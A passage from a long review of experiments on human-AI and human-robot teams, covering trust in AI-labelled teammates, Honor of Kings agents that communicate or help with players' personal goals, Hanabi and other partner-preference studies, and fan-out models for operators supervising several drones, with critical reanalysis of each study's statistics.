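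That analysis would also be more useful to someone who already manages a mixed team and wants to know whether it would do better if its members understood one another better, which cannot be determined from the published regression.

### Listening skills in a silent teammate

The survey came from research on human teams. Its items include "My teammates consistently demonstrate effective listening skills" and one about whether a teammate "strives to express his or her opinion". The interaction part also covers informal communication and collaborative decision-making.

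These items are a poor fit for agents that could not send messages. A participant could reasonably give an agent the lowest rating for expressing opinions, even if it sent the right truck every time. Some of the 31-point drop may therefore reflect the missing chat function rather than poor mutual understanding. McNeese and colleagues do not break down the published averages by item, so we can't tell how much.

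The items also refer to different teammates in different conditions. "My teammates" are two people in an all-human team and two agents in a team with two AIs. In a team with one AI, the participant has to give a single answer about a person who can chat and an agent that cannot. Teams with one AI rated themselves less than a point higher than teams with two, even though they included a second person. People may have answered mainly with the agent in mind, or one silent member may have been enough to make the group feel less like a team.

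Testing an all-human team in which one member could not use the chat would help separate the effect of silence from the effect of being an AI. If the team's ratings also fell to about 44, silence would be enough to explain the drop. If they stayed near 75, the cause would have to be something else about the agents, such as the label "AI" or the way they played.

### When a person plays the AI

Other experiments have isolated the effect of labeling a teammate as AI by having people play the AI, a method known as Wizard of Oz. In *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?*, Musick and colleagues (2021) had 46 all-human teams complete a simulated task, and in two conditions they led people to believe that one or more of their teammates were autonomous agents. They then interviewed the teams and found that the recurring themes differed according to how many humans and agents people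 thought were on the team. This suggests that belief alone can change how people describe a team, although interviews do not measure how large the change is.

Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *Would you trust an AI team member?*, measured how labelling a teammate as an AI affected trust. Most participants were students at a German university, and some in the second study came from a Dutch one. Teams planned a fitness app by text chat, and each member held information that the others needed. In some teams, the software developer was a person presented as an AI. Developers in both conditions practised the same communication guidelines, which included sticking to facts and avoiding emotion, so their writing style should have been similar.

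The first study had 247 two-member teams. As predicted, people saw the supposed AI as less trustworthy and therefore trusted it less. Cognitive trust, which is trust in a teammate's competence and reliability, averaged 3.95 on a five-point scale for the supposed AI and 4.25 for a human developer (p < .005). Affective trust, which concerns emotional closeness, did not differ significantly (p = .378), and neither did team performance (p = .558).

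The people who played the AI also gave lower ratings. Their trust in the designer averaged 3.57, compared with 3.85 among developers who appeared as themselves (p < .01). The designer was openly human in both conditions, so distrust of AI can't explain the difference. The designers may have treated a supposed AI more coldly, or pretending to be a machine may have made it harder to feel part of the team. In either case, the label affected both partners, so the designers' lower ratings can't be read purely as a judgement about AI.

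The second study had 106 three-member teams, made up of either three people or two people and a supposed AI. Cognitive trust in the software developer was nearly the same in both types of team (3.93 and 3.95, p = .869), and trust in the team as a whole did not differ significantly either. Georganta and Ulfert suggest that having more humans on the team may remove the AI's disadvantage.

The evidence for this is weak. The researchers studied pairs and trios in two separate studies and did not randomly assign people to one or the other. A significant result in one study and a non-significant result in the other do not show that the two results differ. A rough test using the published averages, of whether the gap in cognitive trust was smaller in trios than in pairs, gives a p-value of about 0.07. The gap in affective trust was larger in trios (0.23 points) than in pairs (0.11 points), although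 neither gap was significant. If a second human made people more comfortable with an AI teammate, the gap in affective trust would probably not be larger in trios.

### Agents that pretend to be human

In *Team Performance and User Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Agent Teams*, Abuhaimed and Sen (2024) had an agent pretend to be a person. They studied ad hoc teams, whose members start work without knowing one another's abilities. The team answered four types of question, such as identifying a language or a landmark. One member assigned each type to someone on the team, everyone answered their share, and the team then saw the results and could adjust.

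In one set of experiments, 260 people each worked with one agent, which identified itself as either an agent or a human. This did not significantly affect the team's accuracy or the person's satisfaction with their teammate. When the agent assigned the questions, teams answered 70% correctly if it identified itself as an agent and 69% if it identified itself as human. When the person assigned them, the figures were 67% and 66%.

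Abuhaimed and Sen conclude that people are increasingly willing to see agents as peers. Alternatively, the partners may have had too little contact for the label to matter. They exchanged assignments, results and estimates of their own ability, whereas the partners in Georganta and Ulfert's study discussed a series of joint decisions. Abuhaimed and Sen also do not report whether people believed the disguised agent was human.

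In a separate experiment, 130 people each worked with two agents. These are the averages, with satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Person assigns questions | Agent assigns questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 71% | 82% |
| Satisfaction with the result | 3.90 | 4.22 |
| Satisfaction with the way of assigning questions | 4.14 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the agents | 4.01 | 3.96 |

Handing the assignments to an agent significantly improved the score and people's satisfaction with the result. The other two differences were not significant, and people were no more satisfied with the agents.

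People who worked with only one agent preferred to assign the questions themselves. The difference was clear when they thought their partner was human (4.03 versus 3.60) but weaker when they knew it was an agent (3.87 versus 3.54). Abuhaimed and Sen call the weaker difference significant, but their test statistic of 1.9 gives a p-value of about 0.06 unless they had planned a one-sided test.

They suggest that people with more than one teammate may stop caring who assigns the work. But the comparison between team sizes is across separate experiments, as in Georganta and Ulfert's research. The extra agent also made the task easier. The software decided at random whether each agent's answer was correct, with a fixed chance of success for each type of question. With two agents and a person, there are more team members to choose from for each type, so a good assignment can achieve more. People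 may have minded losing control less because the team was doing well.

### An AI that talks the most

In *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026), Nixon, Choi and colleagues studied a talkative AI. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes their experiment in detail. Groups of students at the University of California, Irvine, had about 18 minutes to decide by text chat whether to send rescuers after a stranded climber. Of the 33 groups, 17 had three students and 16 had two students and an AI. The AI used a Google language model and had instructions to act as a peer rather than a helpful assistant.

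The AI was the most talkative member in each of the 16 groups it joined, but its messages contained less new information than the students' messages. Nixon and colleagues analysed the chats with software that estimates how much each message picks up on what others have written. Students' responsiveness to others averaged 0.065 in groups with an AI and 0.098 in all-student groups. Others also picked up less on students' own contributions in groups with an AI (0.068, compared with 0.099 in all-student groups).

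The students reported a weaker sense of belonging with an AI than without one (average ratings of 4.58 and 5.27), although this difference was borderline significant after a correction for multiple tests. They also felt that influence was shared less equally.

Individual students also contributed less in groups with an AI. SmarterArticles finds this surprising, because two students might be expected to fill the space left by a third. But the groups still had three members. If contribution is measured as share of the conversation, an AI that always takes more than a third leaves the students with less than a third each on average, so their lower participation would only reflect how much the AI talked.

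Among groups with an AI, students felt less valued when the AI took up more of the conversation (r = −0.52). With only 16 groups, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to −0.81, so the link could be anywhere from negligible to very strong. A dominant AI may make students feel overlooked, or the AI may say more in groups where students are already disengaged.

Nixon and colleagues point out that groups with an AI had two humans, while all-student groups had three. A student in a group with an AI had only one other human to respond to, so some of the loss could come from missing a third student. It would help to add pairs of students without an AI, and groups of three students in which one is told to talk as much as the AI did. Comparing the AI groups with the pairs would show what the AI adds or takes away, and comparing them with the groups that include a talkative student would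 show whether the problem is the AI or any teammate who dominates the conversation.

The gap between the two kinds of group did not grow or shrink significantly during the discussion, so the researchers conclude that the social drawback appears immediately. But with only 33 groups and 18 minutes of discussion, the study could easily have missed a gradual change. It also can't show whether students who worked with the same AI for several weeks would learn to overcome this drawback.

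In NeoCITIES, people rated their teams poorly when the AI could not speak, and in the rescue discussion they felt less belonging when it spoke more than anyone else. Letting an AI teammate speak is therefore probably not enough to make people feel like a team, and how it speaks may matter as much. *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) can help test this because it varied how the AI took part. It placed 224 students in 97 groups, of which 30 were all-human, 33 included a supportive AI, and 34 included an AI that challenged the others' ideas. The students believed that all their teammates were human. The effects of the supportive and challenging AIs can be compared directly because both kinds of group had two people and one AI, whereas a comparison with the all-human groups mixes the effect of gaining an AI with that of losing a person.

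## Experiments that compare differently designed AI teammates

Some experiments keep the number of people and agents the same and change only how the agents behave. Researchers at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, made two such comparisons in the video game Honor of Kings. In *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023) let agents exchange simple commands with people. Teams with these agents won more often, and players liked the agents better. In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents to help players reach their personal goals. Players liked these agents better too, although teams with them won slightly fewer matches.

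### A five-a-side battle

Honor of Kings is a multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA) in which two teams of five fight on a symmetrical map. Each player controls one of more than 100 heroes. A team wins by destroying the crystal in the other team's base. Players also fight enemy heroes, attack defensive towers and kill monsters for resources. Matches in the experiments lasted 10 to 20 minutes.

Players need to control their own hero well, for example by dodging attacks, and they need a strategy for the whole map, such as knowing when to join teammates in killing a dragon. Tencent's earlier agent, Wukong, could easily beat top human players, but its strategy was unlike theirs, and it had no way to show human teammates what it was about to do.

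The two studies used nearly the same procedure. The game's provider recruited 30 players with more than three years of experience, 15 from the best 1% ("top players") and 15 from the best 30% ("general players"). Each played 20 matches with four agents as teammates against AI opponents, without knowing which kind of agent their teammates were. The researchers slowed the agents' reactions from 193 to 320 milliseconds to match the level of top players.

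After every match, the player rated the four agents together, from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("perfect").

### Agents that exchange commands with people

A command in the 2023 study consists of a place, a task and a time limit, such as going to the dragon and attacking it until it is dead. The researchers divided the map into 144 squares and set the time limit at 20 seconds, long enough for people to finish about 80% of such plans. Players sent commands with the game's existing signal buttons and saw the agents' commands as the same kind of signal.

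The agents used three neural networks. The first learned to propose commands from recorded matches of top players. The second carried out a command. The third compared the available commands, including the agent's own, and picked the one it estimated to be most valuable. An agent could therefore ignore a player's command if another looked more useful.

Gao and colleagues compared these agents with two alternatives. Silent agents followed only their own plans and played about as well as Wukong. Random agents exchanged commands with people but chose which to follow at random. The agents could not communicate with each other, so better coordination among them can't explain the results. The table gives the share of matches won.

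| Agents | 1 general player, 4 agents | 1 top player, 4 agents | 2 top players, 3 agents | 3 top players, 2 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 23% | 42% | 26% | 8% |
| Random | 5% | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| Communicating | 37% | 54% | 39% | 18% |

The communicating agents did best in every arrangement. Gao and colleagues describe the improvement as significant but do not report a statistical test or the number of matches behind each percentage. If the players divided their 20 matches evenly among the three kinds of agent, each figure for teams with one person comes from about 100 matches. In that case, the gain over the silent agents has a p-value of about 0.03 for general players, 0.09 for top players and 0.008 for both groups together. These p-values are rough because the calculation treats matches by the same player as independent.

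The results for teams with two or three people are less certain. The 15 top players each played ten more matches in each arrangement, but each match used two or three of them, so there may have been only 75 matches with two people and 50 with three, split among three kinds of agent. The gains of 13 and 10 percentage points are similar to those with one person, but neither is reliable by itself.

Teams with more people won less often, whichever agents they used. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the agents playing better than the people, as agents also did in NeoCITIES.

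Overall ratings rose from 2.7 with silent agents to 4.3 with communicating ones among general players, and from 2.5 to 4.5 among top players. Players may have liked the communication, the extra wins or both. The ratings of the random agents give some indication of which mattered more:

| Rating (1 to 5) | Players | Silent | Random | Communicating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the player's commands | General | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
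| Response to the player's commands | Top | 2.2 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Overall preference | General | 2.7 | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| Overall preference | Top | 2.5 | 1.2 | 4.5 |

Players thought the random agents responded to commands slightly better than the silent ones, but liked them much less overall. Gao and colleagues conclude that players value collaboration, though not as much as winning. However, players found the random agents' commands unreasonable (average ratings of 1.9 and 1.7) and followed them only about half as often as the communicating agents' commands. Bad advice every 20 seconds could annoy players even when their team is winning.

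A better experiment would compare the communicating agents with a silent agent strong enough to win as often as they do. If players still preferred the communicating agents, a higher win rate could not be the reason.

### Agents that help with personal goals

For the 2024 study, Gao and colleagues asked the 30 participants what they wanted from a match. Each could vote for up to five goals from a list of eight, or add others. A high MVP (most valuable player) score received the most votes, ahead of winning. The other goals in the top five were to take part in team fights, have more highlights (such as killing several enemies in quick succession) and collect more resources.

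To build helpful agents, the researchers tried the simple method of rewarding them whenever the player did well. These agents followed the player around for entire matches and won so rarely that the researchers left them out of the tests with people. The agents had earned rewards even when the player would have succeeded without them, which is another case of the credit assignment problem.

Gao and colleagues' solution is to reward only "positive human gain", meaning the improvement that the agent makes to the player's results. They first trained a network to predict how well the player would do from any point in a match with ordinary Wukong agents. They then subtracted this baseline from what the player achieved with the new agent:

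human gain = what the player achieves − what the player would be expected to achieve with ordinary agents

Suppose a player would normally earn 6 points after a certain moment. If an agent comes to help and the player earns 8, the gain is 2. If the agent stays away and the player earns 6, the gain is 0, whereas the simple method would have credited the agent with all 6 points. If the agent takes a monster that the player wanted and the player earns only 5, the gain is −1.

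Training then subtracts the average positive gain in that situation from each gain. If that average is 1.5, the three actions count as +0.5, −1.5 and −2.5. The agent therefore learns to prefer actions that help more than usual. This resembles the difference reward in the warehouse example, except that the baseline is a prediction.

The agents also kept their original rewards for playing well, and half of their training took place in teams of only agents, so that they would not lose their ability to win. A program that played at the level of top players took the human's place during training.

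The test with people compared these helpful agents with ordinary Wukong agents:

| Result | General players, ordinary agents | General players, helpful agents | Top players, ordinary agents | Top players, helpful agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 34% | 30% | 52% | 46.7% |
| MVP score | 7.44 | 9.10 | 8.86 | 10.28 |
| Highlights | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Participation rate | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
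| Resources collected | 4.98 | 5.80 | 5.30 | 6.28 |
| Gaming experience (1 to 5) | 2.40 | 4.01 | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Overall preference (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.95 | 3.06 | 4.19 |

Every personal result improved, and so did the ratings. The survey described the middle rating for experience and preference as "close to teaming up with human teammates". By that standard, top players found the ordinary agents about as good as human teammates and the helpful ones better. One player wrote that the ordinary agents "frequently left me feeling isolated and undervalued". Some CuisineWorld players similarly felt sidelined.

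The higher personal scores mainly show that the training worked, because the agents had been trained to raise those scores. The players' ratings are more independent evidence that they had a better time, but the instructions may have affected those ratings. Gao and colleagues told all participants that their agent teammates would help them achieve their individual goals. The ordinary agents weren't trained to do that, so players may have rated them lower for not giving the promised help. The command study has the same weakness, because its participants were told that agents would send signals, but the silent agents never did.

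### Did the helpful agents really win less?

If the players in the 2024 study divided their matches evenly, each group of 15 played 150 matches with each kind of agent, which fits the published percentages. Top players would then have won 78 matches with the ordinary agents and 70 with the helpful ones, and general players 51 and 45. Across both groups, players would have won 14 fewer matches with the helpful agents, out of 300 played with each kind.

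The difference in the matches with people is too small to rule out chance. The p-value is about 0.36 for top players, 0.46 for general players and 0.24 for both together. The 95% confidence interval for the combined effect runs from a loss of about 13 percentage points to a gain of about 3, so the results are compatible with a fairly large loss, a small one or none. Detecting a true loss of 4.7 points 80% of the time would have required about 1,700 matches with each kind of agent.

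The simulated matches are stronger evidence. Each kind of agent played 10,000 games with the program that stood in for a human, which is usually enough to detect a difference of two percentage points. Gao and colleagues found a slight drop in wins in these matches too.

The team won fewer matches when the agents were set to give more weight to the player's goals. In another test, the agents helped the player with these goals only when the team's position was good enough, and otherwise concentrated on winning. The stricter this condition, the more matches the team won and the lower the player's personal scores. Such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, so the trade-off is probably real, at least in the simulation.

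The program was a reasonable substitute for top players, who won 52% of their matches when they played with ordinary agents against a team of the program and four ordinary agents. General players won only 34%, so the simulation is less informative about them. Real players may also change how they play when agents help them. They might learn to use the help better, which would reduce the loss, or take more risks because they expect to be rescued.

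### Whose goal counts as performance?

The helpful agents may have cost their teams some wins, but whether they performed worse depends on whose goals are used to judge them. The researchers told players to win as often as possible and paid them $5 per match plus $2 for each win. By this standard, the helpful agents did slightly worse. But with these agents, players did better on four of the five goals they had chosen themselves.

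The survey of goals does not show that players would give up wins for a higher personal score. More players listed a high MVP score than listed winning, but a player's first and fifth most important goals counted equally, so many of those players may still have cared more about winning. The stakes in the experiment were also low. With a $2 bonus, winning 4.7% fewer matches costs a player about nine cents per match. Players might feel differently in matches that affect their rank.

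An MVP score may also mean less if the agents help produce it. General players with helpful agents scored higher than top players with ordinary ones (9.10 versus 8.86), so the score no longer showed who was the better player. Participants enjoyed the help over a few matches, but they might lose interest once they realised how much of their success came from the agents.

Letting players decide what counts as performance is also easier in a game than it would be at work. In a match against AI opponents, the player is more or less the only person the result has to satisfy, but a warehouse has customers. If an agent left the most interesting orders for the person and other orders went out late as a result, the person might enjoy the work more, but the customers would be worse off. Researchers should therefore report the two effects separately.

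Gao and colleagues suggest adjusting the agents to whether the player prefers winning or pursuing personal goals. This is straightforward with one person, but two people might want different settings. Their goals can also conflict, since only one player can take a given monster. The researchers tested the helpful agents only in teams with one person, so they did not have to decide whose goals should come first.

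### A partner with strange moves

Wins and ratings both rose in the command study, but in the personal-goals study ratings rose while wins probably fell. Experiments with a single AI partner help explain why the two measures can diverge, although none shows how people respond to several agents at once.

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared two AI partners in a cooperative card game. Hanabi players try to stack the cards of each suit in order. They can see their teammates' cards but not their own, so they depend on a limited number of hints. One partner was a bot that followed hand-written rules. The other had learned the game through reinforcement learning and was designed to play with unfamiliar partners. It had achieved the highest score ever for two AI agents that had never played together.

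MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports that its researchers had 29 people play a series of games with each of two partners, a rule-based bot and a learned agent, without telling them which was which. The scores did not differ significantly, but all 29 preferred the rule-based bot. They disliked the learned agent even when the team scored well. One player considered the rule-based bot dumb but workable, and another got a headache from the stress of the learned agent's bad play.

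In the study, moves that looked strange or illogical damaged trust the most, especially if they had no obvious benefit soon afterwards. This makes sense in Hanabi, where a hint is useful only if the partner interprets it correctly. Participants who considered themselves experts gave up on the learned agent more often, perhaps because they had firmer expectations about what a hint should mean.

In Honor of Kings, an agent can do something odd on the other side of the map without affecting the player's next move, so predictability may matter less. But a player with four agents has more behaviour to interpret and may not notice which agent caused a problem. If the four are copies of one program, the player only has to learn how it behaves once.

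*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) investigated which features of a Hanabi agent predict whether people will like it. The researchers first measured how a range of agents behaved when playing with each other, then had 241 people play with a selection of them. The diversity of an agent's actions, its strategic dominance and its ability to work with other AI agents predicted people's preferences better than the score that the person and the agent achieved together.

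Developers could measure these features before recruiting participants. But each agent has only one value for a feature such as action diversity, however many people play with it, so the evidence for these links depends more on the number of agents than on the 241 participants. With only a few agents, a feature could match people's preferences by coincidence.

### A partner that takes the person's targets

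People may also dislike a partner that is easy to understand if it gets in their way. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, analysed data from 287 people who played a game with one agent at a time. Both players moved around a circular area and collected targets worth different numbers of points. Each target disappeared once either player caught it, and the screen showed the person's score, the agent's score and the team's total.

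The experiment compared five agents. The "Ignorant" agent planned the best route for itself without considering the person. The other four avoided any target that the person was already pursuing, and three of these had an additional rule. Each participant played with two agents and chose a favourite, once with at most five targets on the screen and once with at most 15.

| Agent | Behaviour | Chosen with 5 targets | Chosen with 15 targets |
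|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Ignores the person's plans | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Avoids the person's targets | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Also stays in the half of the area away from the person | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Also waits about as long as the person between targets | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Also goes for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

Few people chose the Ignorant agent, even though its teams scored well. With five targets, its teams scored highest, closely followed by those with the Omit agent. With 15 targets, the Omit agent's teams were slightly ahead, but not significantly. Having an agent avoid the person's targets could therefore make it much more popular with little or no loss in team score.

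The Bottom-Feeder's popularity depended on how many valuable targets there were. Leaving them to the person seemed helpful when they were scarce, but made less sense when there were plenty for both players.

Using a statistical model of people's choices, Mayer and colleagues found that people tended to prefer agents whose scores were close to their own. With five targets, people also tended to reject agents that "stole" targets the person was already pursuing. The helpful agents in Honor of Kings learned to leave monsters for the player, so players may have liked them for a similar reason.

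Mayer and colleagues also conclude that the scores themselves did not drive preferences, but their evidence is inconclusive. The Bayes factors for the person's score and the agent's score were between 0.8 and 1.4, and a value near 1 means that the data fit the presence and absence of an effect about equally well. The model may also have had trouble separating the effects of the two scores from the effect of the gap between them, because whenever the agent is ahead, the gap is just the agent's score minus the person's.

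Participants' ratings of the two agents predicted their choices between them better than the behavioural measures did (81% to 84% correct, compared with 62%). But participants gave these ratings immediately before choosing. Somebody who has just called one agent more fun will probably choose it, so the ratings and the choices partly measure the same opinion.

These findings may change with several agents. Four Omit agents would never take the target the person was pursuing, but they could catch every other target and leave the person with nothing to do next. It is also unclear whether the person would judge equal contribution by comparing their score with each agent's or with all the agents' combined. The person could have the lowest score of the five even if every agent was considerate.

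### A partner that shows what it believes

Designers can also show the person more of an agent's reasoning without changing its behaviour. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) tested this in a game where a person walks to one of four stations. The agent has to infer from the person's movements which station they are heading for, then bring the right tool. The fewer steps this takes, the better the result.

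The final analysis included 279 participants in three groups. One group could always see which stations the agent still considered possible, another could see this by pressing a button, and the third never saw it. The agent followed the same rules in every group.

The information did not improve performance. The groups barely differed in the number of steps (p = .965) or the time they took (p = .928). If the groups were about the same size, a difference much larger than a third of a standard deviation is unlikely. Participants may already have learned enough from the agent's movements, since about 65% noticed that it responded to the direction they walked.

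According to the paper's subtitle, sharing beliefs "Boosts Collaboration Perception, Not Performance". The evidence that it improves perception is weak. Neither satisfaction ratings (p = .11) nor workload (p = .235) differed significantly between the groups. The claim about perception is based on themes that ChatGPT identified in participants' written answers and one of the researchers then checked. For example, 36% of people who never saw the agent's beliefs expressed confusion, while 49% of those who always saw them described trying to influence the agent.

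Amitai and colleagues instructed ChatGPT to look for differences between the groups, which made it more likely to find some, and they did not test whether the differences were significant. The answers suggest that people who saw the agent's beliefs approached the game more strategically. That does not mean they found the collaboration better, and almost half of the people who had the button still complained that the agent was inefficient or unresponsive.

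Seeing an agent's beliefs could be more useful in a larger team, because nobody can watch four agents closely enough to infer what each one believes. It could also be more distracting, particularly if the agents disagree about what the person wants. The experiment can't show which effect would be stronger.

### A partner that adapts

An agent that uses its beliefs to adjust its own behaviour may help more than one that only displays them. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) tested such an agent in a version of Overcooked. The researchers recorded games between many different AI players and sorted their styles of play into groups. They then trained the agent to work well with each group.

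During a game, the agent predicts what a partner from each group would do next and gives more weight to the groups whose predictions match what its actual partner does. It then plays the way it learned to play with the most likely group. It always keeps some weight on the other groups, so it can adjust quickly when the partner changes strategy. When the researchers switched the agent's AI partner halfway through a test game, the agent adapted, but a version without this safeguard did not.

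The researchers recruited 119 people, who each played for four minutes with the adaptive agent and with two others, GAMMA and BR. GAMMA had trained with a wide variety of simulated partners but did not classify its partner during the game. BR had trained directly with the recorded AI players. The researchers slowed all the agents to a human pace, so people were less likely to be simply reacting to differences in speed.

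Teams with the adaptive agent scored higher than teams with either alternative (p < .05 for both comparisons). Participants also rated the adaptive agent higher for trust and for how smoothly the team worked, but these ratings were significantly higher only than BR's. The study therefore shows that an agent can improve both performance and experience, but compared with GAMMA, the more sophisticated alternative, only the performance gain is clear.

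One reason may be that fewer people's ratings were usable. The researchers excluded inactive players from the scores. For the ratings, they excluded anyone who failed questions designed to catch careless answers. Judging by the degrees of freedom, the analysis of scores included 86 people and the analysis of ratings only 64. The results for smoothness (p = .02) and trust (p = .04) would also not be statistically significant after a strict correction for the use of five questionnaires.

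The adaptive agent's behavior suggests one reason why performance and ratings sometimes improve together. If two cooks go for the same plate, the team loses time and the person may get annoyed, so an agent that avoids this improves both measures. Commands in Honor of Kings could also improve both, by helping players and agents get to the right place together. By contrast, leaving a monster for the player pleases the player but does not give the team any more monsters.

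The researchers write that their mathematical framework extends to any number of agents, but they tested it only in pairs. In a larger team, four adaptive agents might all conclude that the person is going to cook, and all decide to wash the plates. The agents would need to adapt to each other as well as to the person, who would also be adjusting to them.

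## Studies of one person with several robots or drones

A player in Honor of Kings controls one hero, regardless of what the four agents are doing. Older research studies supervision, where an operator directs several robots or drones and returns to each one when it needs help. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich describe the goal as building "effective servants" that make human attention go further, so they do not see the machines as equals.

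Some CuisineWorld players felt sidelined because the agents could manage without them. For a person operating several robots or drones, the main risk is instead that several will need help at once, so researchers have tried to work out how many machines one person can serve.

### Fan-out

A robot's neglect time is how long it can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Its interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working well again. Together they determine how much of the operator's time one robot takes up:

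attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

Fan-out is the number of such robots that one person can serve, which is 1 divided by the attention demand:

fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can fly well unattended for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. It takes up 30 of every 120 seconds, or a quarter of the operator's time, so one person can serve four drones. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) explains the formula by counting how many other drones the operator can attend to while the first flies alone. In this example, the operator has time for three 30-second visits, and the formula's "plus one" adds the first drone, for a total of four.

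The table shows the effect of changing the number of drones, assuming the operator visits them in turn and loses no time between visits. A drone counts as working while the operator attends to it.

| Drones | Operator time needed | Time each drone spends waiting | Drones working on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 2 |
| 3 | 75% | 0% | 3 |
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 4 |
| 5 | 125% | 20% | 4 |
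| 8 | 200% | 50% | 4 |

Adding drones beyond four does not improve the mission result, because each extra drone only makes the others wait longer. Researchers could not tell from the score alone whether a team had four busy drones or eight that spent half their time waiting.

Olsen and Goodrich suggest two ways to measure fan-out. Researchers can add robots until the team's performance levels off, which is realistic but takes many trials. They can also give people more robots than they can handle and count, at regular intervals, how many are working. In their example, an operator with eight drones would have four working on average.

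Measured fan-out also gives an estimate of mental effort, which is hard to observe directly. If the drones have a neglect time of 90 seconds but the measured fan-out is 2.5, each visit must take about 90/(2.5 − 1) = 60 seconds. If the operator touches the controls for 30 of those seconds, they may spend the other 30 working out what is happening. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood also work backwards from measured fan-out to the effort of interacting with the robots.

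### What the formula leaves out

Four drones would keep the operator in the example busy all the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Three drones would take up 75% of the operator's time, so a cautious designer would assign only two.

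The formula also treats interaction time as fixed, but it probably grows with the number of robots. Olsen and Goodrich divide the effort of interacting into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and expressing that plan as a command. More robots make the choice harder and leave more situations to remember. Software can choose the next robot automatically, but Olsen and Goodrich warn that this may make the robot's situation harder to understand, because the operator does not know why it needs attention. The same difficulty could affect someone who runs several software agents at work.

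Neglect time depends on what counts as acceptable performance. Crandall and colleagues had 40 people steer simulated robots through mazes while secondary tasks kept them away from each robot for set periods. After 30 seconds of neglect, robots that followed a series of waypoints still worked at about 40% of capacity, while robots that needed a joystick or an instruction at every junction had almost stopped making progress. If the mission requires 30% of capacity, the waypoint robots have a neglect time of at least 30 seconds, but if it requires 50%, their neglect time is under 30 seconds. The same robots can therefore have a different fan-out on a more demanding mission.

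Another problem is that a robot can seem to be doing well while it is making a mistake. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that moves quickly towards its target but is heading into a dead end. A measure based on distance from the target would count this as useful work until the robot had to turn back.

### Drones that wait for help

Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time to the formula:

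fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone in the example waits 30 seconds for attention, fan-out falls from 4 to 90/60 + 1 = 2.5. A drone may wait because the operator is helping another one, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help.

To measure these delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Most participants had military or piloting experience. Each completed an easier and a harder 30-minute session, using one of four versions of the software. The simplest version showed the schedule as a table, and the most automated one armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator stopped it within 30 seconds.

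Most of the waiting occurred because operators did not realise that a drone needed attention. This kind of waiting averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waiting while the operator dealt with another drone. Including both kinds lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% for the most automated version of the software and by up to 67% for the others.

One version recommended schedule changes to prevent busy periods. People who used it spent so much time trying to perfect the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and more drones had to wait for attention. Only three people used each version, so the ranking of the four versions is uncertain. Still, the result shows that software meant to reduce workload can take attention away from the machines.

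The new formula is also of limited use for choosing a team size, because everyone supervised four drones and the waiting times partly depend on that number. There would be less queuing with two drones and probably much more with eight. Designers would need to measure the delays again for each team size.

### Testing the predictions with three robots

Fan-out is easiest to calculate when the machines are independent. Crandall and colleagues call robots independent when none can do another's job or affect how well another performs. Drones that each search their own area are close to independent, unlike cooks who share a kitchen.

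Crandall and colleagues tested whether measurements of individual robots can predict how a team will perform. They had 13 people search mazes with robots that either needed an instruction at each junction or planned their own route to an area the operator chose. They used the results to predict how long an operator with three robots would take to collect nine targets. Another 24 people then did this task with different combinations of the two kinds of robot.

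The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex mazes, teams with two or three of the robots that needed frequent instructions finished much faster than predicted. Operators parked the robots in different areas and moved each one only when a target appeared nearby. This worked because any robot could collect any target, so the robots were not independent after all. A parked robot performs badly on the neglect-time measure, but leaving it parked was a good use of the operator's limited attention.

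Teams of different machines are harder to assess. Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot can run unattended long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. Suppose three robots each need 30 seconds of attention, and two can run unattended for 90 seconds but one for only 40. The average neglect time gives a fan-out of 3.4, which suggests that three robots are manageable. But if the operator visits them in turn, the 40-second robot waits 20 seconds in every round. The operator can avoid this by returning to it after every visit to another robot, but only if they know which robot needs the extra visits.

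The simulations that Cummings and Mitchell cite range from one to 12 aircraft per operator. The aircraft also differed in autonomy, so this range does not show how performance changes when the same operator gets more of the same aircraft. None of the experiments discussed here varied the number of machines while recording both mission results and ratings of workload or trust, so it is unclear whether operators feel overloaded before or only after results start to decline.

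### Two robots that stopped responding

A more recent experiment recorded both performance and trust, but with a fixed number of robots. In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues, 2024), 22 people each searched a large room for simulated gas leaks with two robots. Participants did some inspections alone and had to call a robot for others, so they were partly operators and partly teammates. They did not know that two experimenters were driving the robots.

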